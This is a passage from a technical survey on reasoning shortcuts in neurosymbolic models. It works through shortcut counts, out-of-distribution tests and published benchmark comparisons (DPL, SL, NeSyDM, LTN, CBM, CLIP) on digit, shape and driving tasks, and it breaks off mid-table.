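Only the answer for 1 + 1 is correct, so label accuracy falls from 100% to 1 in 18, or 5.6%. The other MNIST-Half shortcuts get the same score because they misread the same digits by different amounts, which changes the size of the errors in the table but never makes them cancel. OOD label accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish these shortcuts, although their F1 and collapse scores differ.

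Concept accuracy hardly changes between the familiar pairs (43%) and the new ones (39%). The extractor reads only 0 and 1 correctly, and these make up 6 of the 14 digits in the familiar pairs and 14 of the 36 in the new ones. It already misreads most digits in the familiar pairs, but its errors show up in the labels only on the new pairs.

The score also depends on which new pairs the OOD set contains. Every shortcut would get a perfect score on a set containing only 1 + 1 and zero on a set containing only 0 + 2.

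### Measured accuracy on new pairs

Experiments in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) closely match this calculation. The paper's method, NeSyDM, starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in one at a time. Each choice can depend on earlier ones, so for a sum of 5 the model can give probability to both (2, 3) and (3, 2) without giving any to (2, 2). DPL and SL can't do this because they treat the two digits as independent.

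NeSyDM's training loss includes an entropy term that rewards the model for spreading probability over several readings of the digits. The unconditional version of this term measures entropy over all digit pairs, while the conditional version includes only pairs that give the correct sum.

The comparison also includes BEARS, the ensembles of disagreeing extractors from Marconato and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on MNIST-Half, and its first row shows the calculated scores of a pure shortcut.

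| Method | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure shortcut (calculated) | 100% | 42.9% | 5.6% | 38.9% |
| DPL | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 39.0% |
| SL | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 38.9% |
| BEARS with DPL | 99.2% | 43.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| BEARS with SL | 99.8% | 42.9% | 0.1% | 38.9% |
| NeSyDM, unconditional | 99.1% | 79.4% | 10.9% | 57.2% |
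| NeSyDM, conditional | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% | 61.8% |

DPL's scores are within half a percentage point of those calculated for the shortcut on all three measures that reveal it. This is strong evidence that its runs learned shortcuts rather than failing in some other way.

SL reads the digits exactly as well as DPL but gets far fewer new sums right, probably because it predicts the sum with a network instead of calculating it from the digits. The only sums in the training labels were 0, 1, 5 and 6. A network that never outputs any other sum can get at most 3 of the 18 new pairs right (1 + 4, 4 + 1 and 3 + 3), even if it reads every digit correctly. SL's OOD score therefore reflects errors in both reading the digits and predicting their sum.

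NeSyDM's label score on the new pairs is 28.3% and DPL's is 5.8%, but always answering 4 would score 27.8%, because five of the 18 pairs add up to 4. The digit scores are better evidence of progress, since NeSyDM classifies 62% of the digits in new pairs correctly and always answering with the same digit would get at most 22%. DPL's label score is far below that of the constant answer, which is typical of an extractor that makes systematic errors rather than guessing.

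On MNIST-EvenOdd, OOD label accuracy ranks DPL and Conditional NeSyDM in the wrong order. DPL gets 7.3% of the new sums and 7.5% of the digits right, while Conditional NeSyDM gets only 0.02% of the sums but 14.3% of the digits right. Neither label score is very informative, because both are probably below what a constant answer would score. The sizes of the rsbench test sets suggest 84 new pairs with 60 examples each, and on such a set always answering 9 would score 12%. Van Krieken and colleagues describe this OOD set as "rather adversarially constructed".

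### The same model with 11% or 44%

OOD label accuracy also depends on how a model turns uncertain concepts into one answer. For each input, van Krieken and colleagues drew 1,000 digit pairs from NeSyDM, added up each pair and predicted the most frequent sum. They also tried taking the most frequent digit for each image and adding those two digits.

Suppose the images show a new pair, two 3s, and the model independently reads each one as 3 in 60% of the samples and as 2 in 40%. The pair adds up to 6 in 36% of the samples and to 5 in 48%, so the most frequent sum is wrong. The most frequent digit for each image is 3, which gives the correct sum, 6.

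On familiar pairs, voting digit by digit can give the wrong sum. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 3, and 45% of the samples are (2, 3), 45% are (3, 2) and 10% are (3, 3). The most frequent sum is 5, which is correct. But 3 is the most frequent digit for each image, so the digit-by-digit answer is 6.

| NeSyDM version | Voting on | Sums, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | sums | 99.1% | 11.0% |
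| Unconditional | digits | 79.4% | 44.1% |
| Conditional | sums | 99.1% | 28.5% |
| Conditional | digits | 60.2% | 33.2% |

Both rows of each version use the same trained networks, yet changing the voting method raises the unconditional version's score on new pairs from 11% to 44% and reverses the ranking of the two versions. Digit accuracy is less sensitive to the voting method. With digit-by-digit voting, it rises from 57% to 70% on new pairs for the unconditional version and stays at about 62% for the conditional version. A published OOD score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the voting method. Choosing the method that does best on the OOD test set would also inflate the score.

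### An ambulance that may cross red lights

As a test of new rules, suppose an ordinary car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, but an ambulance in an emergency must stop only for a pedestrian. The table compares several systems when the four combinations of pedestrian and red light are equally common. The first four systems switch to the emergency rule when it applies. The last is an ordinary network that learned the right actions for a car and has no rules to replace.

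| System | Concept accuracy | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports a red light for either | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Reports a pedestrian for either | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Swaps the two | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Network with no replaceable rules | not applicable | 100% | 75% |

The second and third systems have the same concept accuracy, but they get different scores and make different kinds of errors in an emergency. The one that reports only red lights drives on whenever there is a pedestrian, while the one that reports only pedestrians stops unnecessarily at red lights.

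The ordinary network does not adapt to the new rule, yet it does better than two of the three shortcuts. The two rules disagree only when there is a red light and no pedestrian, so the old behaviour is still right in three of four cases. A new-rule test is informative only if the evaluator knows how often the old and new rules agree.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on SDD-OIA, their synthetic driving task. Their emergency rules change both when the vehicle must stop and when it may turn. They tested DPL, LTN and a CBM, plus an ordinary neural network and a small network that uses image features from CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions. The scores are mean F1 over ten seeds.

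| Model | Labels, ordinary rules | Labels, emergency rules | Drop | Concepts, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| LTN | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

All five models did worse under the emergency rules. For DPL and LTN, the drop is consistent with wrong concepts, since both frameworks can apply the new rules directly to the concepts their extractors predict.

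But the emergency score can't replace a concept score. The CBM had the best concept F1 and the worst emergency score, and the reverse was true of CLIP. If we exclude the ordinary network, the two rankings are exact opposites, although the difference in concept F1 between DPL and LTN is too small to mean much.

### Why the best concepts came last

The CBM's concept score benefited from about 700 training examples with annotations for nine of the 21 concepts, including pedestrians and red lights. Its label score was already the lowest under the ordinary rules. Bortolotti and colleagues blame its single linear final layer, which they consider too simple to compute the actions from the concepts.

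This explanation is only partly convincing for SDD-OIA. A linear layer can represent "stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle" by giving each a positive weight and stopping if the total exceeds a threshold. It can also represent the rule for going forward, with positive weights for reasons to go and larger negative weights for reasons to stop. The layer could therefore have computed at least these two actions from correct concepts. But the concepts were far from correct, with an F1 of 0.61, and the layer may also have learned poor weights.

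The emergency adds another problem for the CBM, because its final layer learned from ordinary traffic that a red light is a reason to stop. Even if the CBM recognizes every concept perfectly, it will stop at red lights in an emergency unless someone retrains or replaces that layer. With DPL, however, an engineer can supply the new rules without retraining.

CLIP's network has no explicit rules to replace either, so its result needs a different explanation. It may have scored well because the old and new rules often agree, as in the small example above, but that can't be the whole reason, since the ordinary network started with a slightly higher label score and fell to 0.47. CLIP's pre-trained features may also have made it more robust to differences between the two test sets. Its low concept F1 is uncertain too, because it comes from a probe of the network's internal activations.

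The ordinary network's scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.19 under the emergency rules, compared with 0.06 for CLIP. The scores may also contain errors, because Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the metric code of rsbench and BEARS. They recomputed the baselines for their own comparison but did not rerun the ambulance experiment.

### Three causes of the same failure

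A wrong label on new data can result from a shortcut, poor perception of unfamiliar images, or a label layer that doesn't carry over to the new task. For example, a driving model trained in daylight may miss pedestrians at night even though it learned the concept correctly. Concept scores on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets help separate these causes.

| Cause of the OOD failure | Concept accuracy, familiar data | Concept accuracy, new data |
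|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | low | low |
| Unfamiliar images | high | low |
| Poor label layer | high | high |

DPL on MNIST-Half fits the first row, with concept accuracy of 43% on familiar pairs and 39% on new ones. It also gets 98% of the familiar sums right using a fixed addition rule, which rules out another possible explanation for low scores on both sets, an extractor that never learned to recognize anything. SL has the same concept scores but also a problem in its label layer, so one model can fail for more than one reason.

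New pairs of familiar digits are a fairly clean test for an extractor that processes each image separately, because it has already encountered all five digits. An extractor that processes both digits as one image could still fail on a 3 next to a 4 just because that pair is new. The published comparison for the ambulance experiment gives concept scores only for the ordinary test set, so readers can't tell how much of a drop in out-of-distribution label F1 came from concepts that were already wrong and how much came from new perception errors.

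High label accuracy on an OOD split doesn't prove that the concepts are right either. An extractor that confuses cyclists with pedestrians would pass the emergency test, because an ambulance has to stop for both.

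## Can shortcuts be counted before any model is trained?

Concept scores and OOD tests require a trained model. The number of shortcuts in a task depends only on the rules, the concept combinations in the training data and the kinds of concept map that the extractor can learn, so a designer can calculate it in advance. Marconato and colleagues introduced the calculation in 2023. It goes through the possible concept maps and keeps those that lead to the right label for every concept vector in the training data:

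$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of maps the extractor can learn, and each term is 1 if the map passes and 0 if it fails. The intended map always passes, so a total of 1 means the task has no shortcuts. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues subtracts 1 to count only the shortcuts, but rsbench does not. The counts below include the intended map unless noted.

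The calculation depends on the assumptions that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. BDD-OIA may not meet these assumptions. For example, if a van could be hiding a pedestrian, the image doesn't determine the concepts.

### Two bits with an exclusive-or label

Suppose the input shows two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ. An extractor that reads both bits together can map each of the four true bit pairs to any of the four concept vectors, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps.

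| True bits | Label | Readings that preserve the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

Each row allows two readings, and the choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps pass. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts.

Suppose a single extractor reads each bit separately. It can only keep the bit, invert it, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two make the bits equal on every input, so the predicted label is always 0. Only keeping and inverting always give the correct label, which leaves two solutions.

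The difference is far larger for ordinary digit addition with all 100 pairs. The number of solutions has 79 digits if the extractor reads both images jointly, but there is exactly one solution if it reads each image separately.

### A formula for joint reading

When the extractor reads all concepts jointly and the training data contain every concept vector, the maps can be counted without checking each one. Each vector can map to any vector with the same label, so a label with *M* concept vectors contributes a factor of *M* to the power *M*. The count is the product of these factors. For XOR, it is 2² × 2² = 16. For the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", one vector leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so the count is 1¹ × 3³ = 27.

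A vector that is missing from the training data can be mapped to any vector, so its factor in the count is the total number of vectors instead. If the XOR data never include (1, 1), the count doubles to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32.

The formula in the overview is correct, but the appendix to the rsbench paper prints a different one, in which every vector, rather than every label, contributes a factor of *M* to the power *M*. For two-bit XOR that gives 4⁴ = 256, which would mean that every possible map solves the task, including one that always outputs (0, 0). The appendix's formula for incomplete data has the same error.

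### How countrss works

The formula doesn't apply when the extractor reads concepts separately, as most digit networks do. For these cases, Bortolotti and colleagues wrote countrss, a program in rsbench that turns the count into a logic problem:

1. It represents a concept map as a matrix of true-or-false entries, with a column for each true value and a row for each predicted value. Three bits have six values, so the matrix has 36 entries. If the extractor reads the first bit's 0 as a 1, the entry in that column and row is true.
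2. It requires exactly one true entry in each column, because a true value can't have two readings. Two values may still share a reading, which allows the map to merge them.
3. A second, smaller matrix records which true concept each predicted concept depends on. Constraints on this matrix describe the extractor. For example, they can require each predicted bit to depend on a different true bit.
4. For every concept vector in the training data, it adds a formula that computes the predicted vector from the matrix and requires the rules to give the correct label.
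5. It passes all the constraints to a model counter, a solver that counts the ways to fill in the entries without violating any constraint.

The solver doesn't have to list the solutions one at a time, and countrss can use an approximate counter for difficult tasks. Users can also add constraints for concept labels, such as requiring the extractor to read 3 correctly, and see how many solutions remain.

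In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended countrss to models that learn their own rules. A solution is then a concept map paired with a set of rules. Suppose the label is 1 when two bits are both 1, and one extractor reads each bit. With fixed rules, only the correct reading gives the right labels. A model that learns its rules can also get the right labels by inverting both bits and learning the rule "both are 0".

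They used small versions of digit addition and of the task whose label is whether a sum is odd or even. Fixing the rules still leaves the second task with 19,531,250 solutions when a single extractor reads each digit separately. The extractor only has to preserve whether each digit is odd or even, or reverse it for all of them, and with ten digits there are 5¹⁰ ways to do each.

### Three bits by hand

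Bortolotti and colleagues tested countrss on three bits with two rules: AND, whose label is 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR, whose label is 1 if an odd number of them are. A hand calculation reproduces their results. In this calculation, each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, so there are six ways to pair them. Each predicted bit can copy its true bit, invert it, always be 0 or always be 1. This gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates.

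| Rule | Training data | Condition on the candidates | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all eight vectors | keep every bit, in any order | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| XOR | all eight vectors | invert none or two of the bits, in any order | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| XOR | one vector | predict the right parity, as half the candidates do | 384 / 2 = 192 |
| AND | one vector, label 1 | predict (1, 1, 1) | 6 × 2³ = 48 |
| AND | one vector, label 0 | predict anything else | 384 − 48 = 336 |

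In the fourth row, each bit has two options, "keep" and "always 1", that turn a true 1 into a predicted 1. A single positive example of AND therefore rules out seven eighths of the candidates, while a negative one rules out only one eighth. A designer limited to a few examples could choose them by comparing how many candidates each rules out.

Bortolotti and colleagues describe these totals as shortcut counts, but each total includes the intended solution. Excluding that solution, AND has five shortcuts and XOR has 23 with complete data.

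The totals for a single example also contain duplicates. An extractor that always outputs (0, 0, 0) behaves the same under all six orderings, but each ordering gives a different matrix. The 384 candidates describe only 272 distinct maps, and without duplicates the last three counts would be 136, 34 and 238. The first two counts would not change, because complete data rule out every map with a constant bit.

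The results depend heavily on how the extractor reads the bits. The table gives the counts for complete data, calculated in the same way.

| Extractor | Candidates | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all three bits jointly | 16,777,216 | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| Reads bits separately but may mix up their order | 384 | 6 | 24 |
| Has a separate network for each position | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| Uses one network for every position | 4 | 1 | 1 |

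Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the second row that XOR is more ambiguous than AND. With joint reading the ranking reverses, and AND has more than twelve times as many solutions as XOR, because seven of its eight vectors share a label. The count therefore depends on the extractor as well as the task, so a published figure is of little use to someone with a different architecture.

### What a count of one guarantees

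The calculation covers only deterministic maps, which give each true concept vector a single reading. Marconato and colleagues explain in the overview that for DPL and SL, a shortcut with varying or uncertain readings is always a mixture of deterministic solutions. So if the intended map is the only deterministic solution, any predictor that reaches the maximum likelihood must have the right concepts on the training distribution.

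The proof also requires that mixing concept vectors with different labels never produces a fully confident label. In digit addition, for example, an extractor that splits its probability equally between (0, 1) and (0, 2) gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, so it can't reach the maximum likelihood. LTN with standard fuzzy operators also meets this condition.

All the frameworks have the same deterministic shortcuts, because they apply the rules identically when the extractor assigns probability 1 to one set of concepts. A designer can therefore count these shortcuts before choosing a framework.

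### Searching for a second solution

To know whether a task is safe, it is enough to check whether a second solution exists. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino write the task in answer set programming, a language for stating possible choices and forbidden combinations. Their program first confirms that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and uses a solver to search for others. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for.

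They also looked for a quicker test based on swaps. If swapping two values turns one solution into another, the task has a shortcut, so a task without shortcuts can't have any such swap. In MNIST-Half, for example, swapping 2 and 3 doesn't give another solution, because the training sum 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 3 + 4 = 7.

But a task can have shortcuts even if every swap breaks a rule. Suppose a task has three symbols with intended values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each value be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the last two solutions are shortcuts. The swap test misses them because they rotate all three values.

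A simple test is unlikely to replace the search, because Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Checking one proposed shortcut is easy, but no known method can efficiently rule out all shortcuts for every task. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

### Counts for eight benchmark tasks

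The solver took about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per task on versions of eight rsbench tasks, though it stopped at 10,000 solutions. The counts below exclude the intended mapping. "One-to-one" means the extractor must use every concept value exactly once. The last column drops that requirement and gives the number of outputs that a repair program had to set to their correct values to eliminate all shortcuts.

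| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNMath | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kand-Logic | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

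The two shortcuts in MNIST-Half are the ones found earlier by solving its four equations. Both map two different digits to the same one, so the one-to-one requirement excludes them. But an ordinary digit network can merge digits, and DPL's scores on this task closely matched those of a shortcut. The zero in the one-to-one column therefore rules out shortcuts only if something in the training forces the extractor to keep all the digits distinct.

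The results for the last four tasks are harder to interpret because Takemura, Inoue and Nishino used two to eight hand-written examples per task instead of the real training sets. They also reduced Kand-Logic from 18 concepts to eight. More examples can only remove solutions, so a count based on a few examples is an upper bound for the full data. "At least 10,000" is a lower bound on that upper bound, so it doesn't show how many shortcuts the full data would leave. We know from other arguments that some would remain. For example, the reasons for stopping in the driving rules are interchangeable.

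The repair program fixes one output at a time. It finds a shortcut, picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong, requires the correct value there and searches again. In MNIST-Half, fixing the reading of 2 was enough. On BDD-OIA and Kand-Logic, the program had to fix every output, which amounts to supervising all the concepts.

In the two reported failures, the program stopped after 100 steps without finding a repair. But each step fixes an output that was not fixed before, so SDD-OIA should need at most 21 steps and CLE4EVR at most eight. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino attribute the SDD-OIA failure to the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. That doesn't explain why the program found no repair at all, and an implementation error seems more likely.

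### Few shortcuts, bad concepts

A task with few shortcuts can still have large concept errors. With complete data, three-bit AND has five shortcuts if the extractor can reorder the bits. Three of them swap two bits and get 67% of the bits right on average, and the other two rotate all three bits and get 50% right. With five outputs, MNIST-Half has only two shortcuts, but each misreads three of the five digits.

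The count also can't predict which solution training will find. An extractor might learn the intended map on a task with thousands of shortcuts, or learn a shortcut on a task with only one. The chance of learning the correct concepts is 1 divided by the number of solutions only if training is equally likely to reach each solution, which the calculation doesn't establish.

The count also does not depend on how often each concept vector occurs. Adding a single example of 0 + 2 = 2 to the 2,940 training examples of MNIST-Half reduces the count to 1. But an extractor with one of the old shortcuts still labels 2,940 of the 2,941 examples correctly, so training may barely penalize the shortcut. The guarantee applies only to predictors that fit every kind of training example perfectly.

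Contradictions in real annotations can make the count meaningless. Song and Hoehndorf audited BDD-OIA and found test images whose annotated concepts contradict the recorded action. If the training set contains one such conflict, the intended map fails the check. If two images have the same concepts but different actions, no map can pass, and the count is 0. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino avoided this problem by writing their own consistent examples for BDD-OIA, so their result applies to an idealized version of the traffic rules rather than the annotated photographs.

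## How do results differ between frameworks?

The number of shortcuts in a task doesn't show which solution a framework will learn. Bortolotti and colleagues compared the five models from the ambulance experiment on MNIST-EvenOdd (the digit-addition task with missing pairs) and Kand-Logic (the task about coloured shapes). DPL and LTN had the rules, the CBM had a concept layer but no rules, and the ordinary network and CLIP had neither. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

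| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DPL | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | CBM | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Ordinary network | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.34 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | CLIP | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
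| Kand-Logic | DPL | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| Kand-Logic | LTN | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Kand-Logic | CBM | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Kand-Logic | Ordinary network | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Kand-Logic | CLIP | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, DPL has the best label F1 (0.94) but a concept F1 of only 0.06. On Kand-Logic, CLIP gets almost every label right but has a concept F1 of 0.32, while the CBM has the best concepts and the worst labels. Choosing the model with the best label F1 would give poor concepts on both tasks.

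### Worse than guessing on MNIST-EvenOdd

Guessing evenly among ten equally common digits would give a concept F1 of 0.10. DPL and LTN score lower because of the sums used in training. The eight training pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders. (*Right for the Right Reasons* lists 1 + 9 = 10 as 7 + 9 = 10, apparently a misprint.) Suppose an extractor reads each image separately and gets every sum right.

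- If it reads 0 as *a*, the sums force it to read 2 and 4 as *a* too high, and 6 and 8 as *a* too low.
- If it reads 1 as *b* too high, it must also read 3 as *b* too high, and 5, 7 and 9 as *b* too low.

Both *a* and *b* can be anything from 0 to 5, which gives 36 solutions. One is the intended solution and 35 are shortcuts, the same number that Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's solver found. All five even digits are wrong if *a* isn't 0, and all five odd digits are wrong if *b* isn't 0. In 25 of the 36 solutions, neither is 0, so the extractor misreads every digit.

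With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the extractor classifies 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and 4 and 9 as 7. It gets every training sum right even though it misclassifies every digit. Its collapse is 0.7 because it uses only three of the ten digits. No extractor can get all the training sums right with fewer than three digits. Two digits can only produce three evenly spaced sums (twice the first, the first plus the second, and twice the second), and the training sums 6, 10 and 12 are not evenly spaced.

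In *Right for the Right Reasons*, SL fits this solution almost exactly. Trained with an entropy term, it had a label F1 of 0.99, a concept F1 of 0.01 and a collapse of 0.70. LTN also had a collapse of 0.70 in the rsbench comparison, but its label F1 was 0.66, so it had not fully solved the task. Some of its concept errors may therefore come from incomplete training rather than a shortcut.

### No collapse and chance-level concepts on Kand-Logic

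LTN has no collapse on Kand-Logic, so it used every combination of shape and colour, but its concept F1 is 0.35. Bortolotti and colleagues don't specify whether this F1 treats shape and colour separately. It probably does, because several failed models on this task score close to one third, the score expected from guessing among three values. If so, LTN, the ordinary network and CLIP are at chance level, and DPL is below it.

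A clean shortcut could also produce an average concept F1 of one third. The Kand-Logic rule allows 72 consistent ways to rename or exchange the colours and shapes. If each run had picked one at random, concept F1 would average 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 between runs. LTN's standard deviation is 0.04, so its runs probably didn't pick clean renamings at random. Its label F1 of 0.77 also suggests that it often confused the values.

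The difference in collapse between LTN (0.00) and DPL (0.69) may have little to do with LTN using fuzzy logic and DPL using probabilistic logic. The published settings for LTN on Kand-Logic include an entropy term, which rewards a model for using all concept values, and those for DPL do not. But elsewhere in the paper, Bortolotti and colleagues mention entropy terms only for MNIST-EvenOdd, so LTN's Kand-Logic runs may not have used one.

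The CBM's label F1 of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low score to the CBM's linear final layer, and here their explanation is convincing. To decide whether two objects, each red or blue, have the same colour, the layer would have to score both matching pairs above a threshold and both mixed pairs below it. It can't do this because, in a weighted sum, the scores for red-red and blue-blue add up to the same total as the scores for red-blue and blue-red.

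Addition doesn't have this problem, because a linear layer can give each possible sum *s* the score 2*s*(*d*₁ + *d*₂) − *s*², where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the digits, and the correct sum always scores highest. This fits the CBM's much higher label F1 of 0.89 on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Driving scenes

On SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving task, the models differ more in collapse than in concept F1.

| Model | Concept F1 | Collapse |
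|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| LTN | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| CBM | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
| Ordinary network | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.28 |
| CLIP | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |

DPL and LTN have the highest collapse, with DPL the worst, but their concept F1 is slightly better than that of the two models without a concept layer. CLIP has the lowest collapse but also the lowest concept F1. Neither measure gives a fair comparison of the frameworks, because the models differed in much more than their use of rules.

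### What the CBM gained from concept labels

The CBM has the best concept F1 on all three tasks, but it is also the only model trained on concept labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd it received 100 annotated examples covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. An extractor that read those four digits perfectly and got all the others wrong would have a macro F1 of 0.40. The CBM scored 0.44, so the annotations alone could account for nearly all of its lead over DPL. On Kand-Logic it received 20 examples, for red, squares and circles.

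Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a CBM without concept labels on the exclusive-or of four bits. Its concept accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.51 for DPL, so it lost its advantage without those labels. This comparison also has a problem, because the CBM got 95% of the task labels right, which no linear layer could do from four bits read separately. The CBM must have had a more flexible final layer, or an extractor that combined information from several images.

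### Different networks, inputs and training

The models also differed in their inputs and pre-training. On Kand-Logic, DPL, LTN and the CBM received the objects already cut out, rescaled and sorted, one at a time, while the ordinary network and CLIP had to find them in the whole image. On SDD-OIA, the same three models started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP's features were also pre-trained, but the ordinary network started from scratch.

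For MNIST-EvenOdd, the description of DPL and LTN is inconsistent. According to the text, they process each digit individually, but the listed network takes both images together and produces 20 outputs, ten for each digit. If the listing is correct, the network could classify a 4 differently depending on the digit beside it, which allows many more shortcuts than the 35 above. The low concept scores would then be partly due to this choice of network rather than to DPL or LTN.

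Bortolotti and colleagues chose the training settings and each model's checkpoint by the highest macro F1 on a validation set, but they don't specify whether this was label F1 or concept F1. If it was concept F1, every model got some indirect help from concept annotations, and DPL's 0.06 was the best result they could find. If it was label F1, the selection did not favour correct concepts, and the comparison is closer to ordinary use, where no concept annotations are available.

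### How TCAV reads concepts from a network without a concept layer

The ordinary network and CLIP output only labels. To estimate their concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). As described earlier, TCAV trains a linear classifier for each concept on the network's activations, typically those of the second-to-last layer, and checks whether a small step in the classifier's direction raises the output. If *f* is the output, *h* the activations and *v* the direction, the concept counts as present when this result is positive:

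$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot v$$

TCAV tests whether a concept would raise the output, which can differ from whether the concept is in the image. Suppose a network's "stop" output is 2*h*₁ − 3*h*₂, where *h*₁ responds to pedestrians and *h*₂ to green lights. The gradient is (2, −3) for every image. Its dot product with the pedestrian direction, (1, 0), is always 2, so TCAV reports a pedestrian even on an empty road. Its dot product with the green-light direction, (0, 1), is always −3, so TCAV never reports a green light, even though the network detects and uses them.

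The gradient can change from image to image if more nonlinear layers follow the recorded one. It must have changed on Kand-Logic, because both networks had low collapse, which shows that their estimated concepts varied. But the sign still depends both on whether the concept is present and on how the network uses it. An evaluator could instead apply TCAV's linear classifier directly to each test image, which would show whether the activations contain the concept but not whether the network uses it.

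Bortolotti and colleagues explain TCAV's errors differently, saying that a linear classifier may be unable to separate a concept in the activations. But TCAV can also be wrong when the classifiers do well on held-out data, and the sign test is then a more likely cause.

The paper also contradicts itself about how TCAV affects collapse. The main text attributes the networks' low collapse partly to noise from TCAV, while the appendix says that TCAV can overestimate collapse and cites the main text for this. Random errors can lower collapse by adding stray predictions of values that would otherwise be unused, but TCAV can also raise collapse because it never reports a concept whose result is negative for every image. The concept and collapse scores of these two networks are therefore weak evidence about what they learned, and a difference of 0.03 in concept F1 between CLIP and LTN on Kand-Logic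 means very little.

### Models that also learn the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) examined models that have to learn the rules along with the concepts. In one example, a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct labels for the three kinds of training pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. For even-odd pairs, it gives −1 instead of 1.

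Both the concepts and the rule in this solution are simpler than the intended ones. Deep Symbolic Learning appears to have learned something similar on the odd-or-even task, where it had a label F1 of 0.94 and a concept F1 of 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues report that known remedies for shortcuts often failed in this setting, even when several were combined. These concept scores come from matching outputs to concepts after training, so they are more lenient than those in the rsbench comparison.

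### The same frameworks in two papers

*Right for the Right Reasons* repeats part of the rsbench comparison with largely the same code. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from rsbench and the second from the later paper. For Kand-Logic, the second number is for the version that processes one object at a time, as the rsbench models do.

| Task | Framework | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
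|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DPL | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
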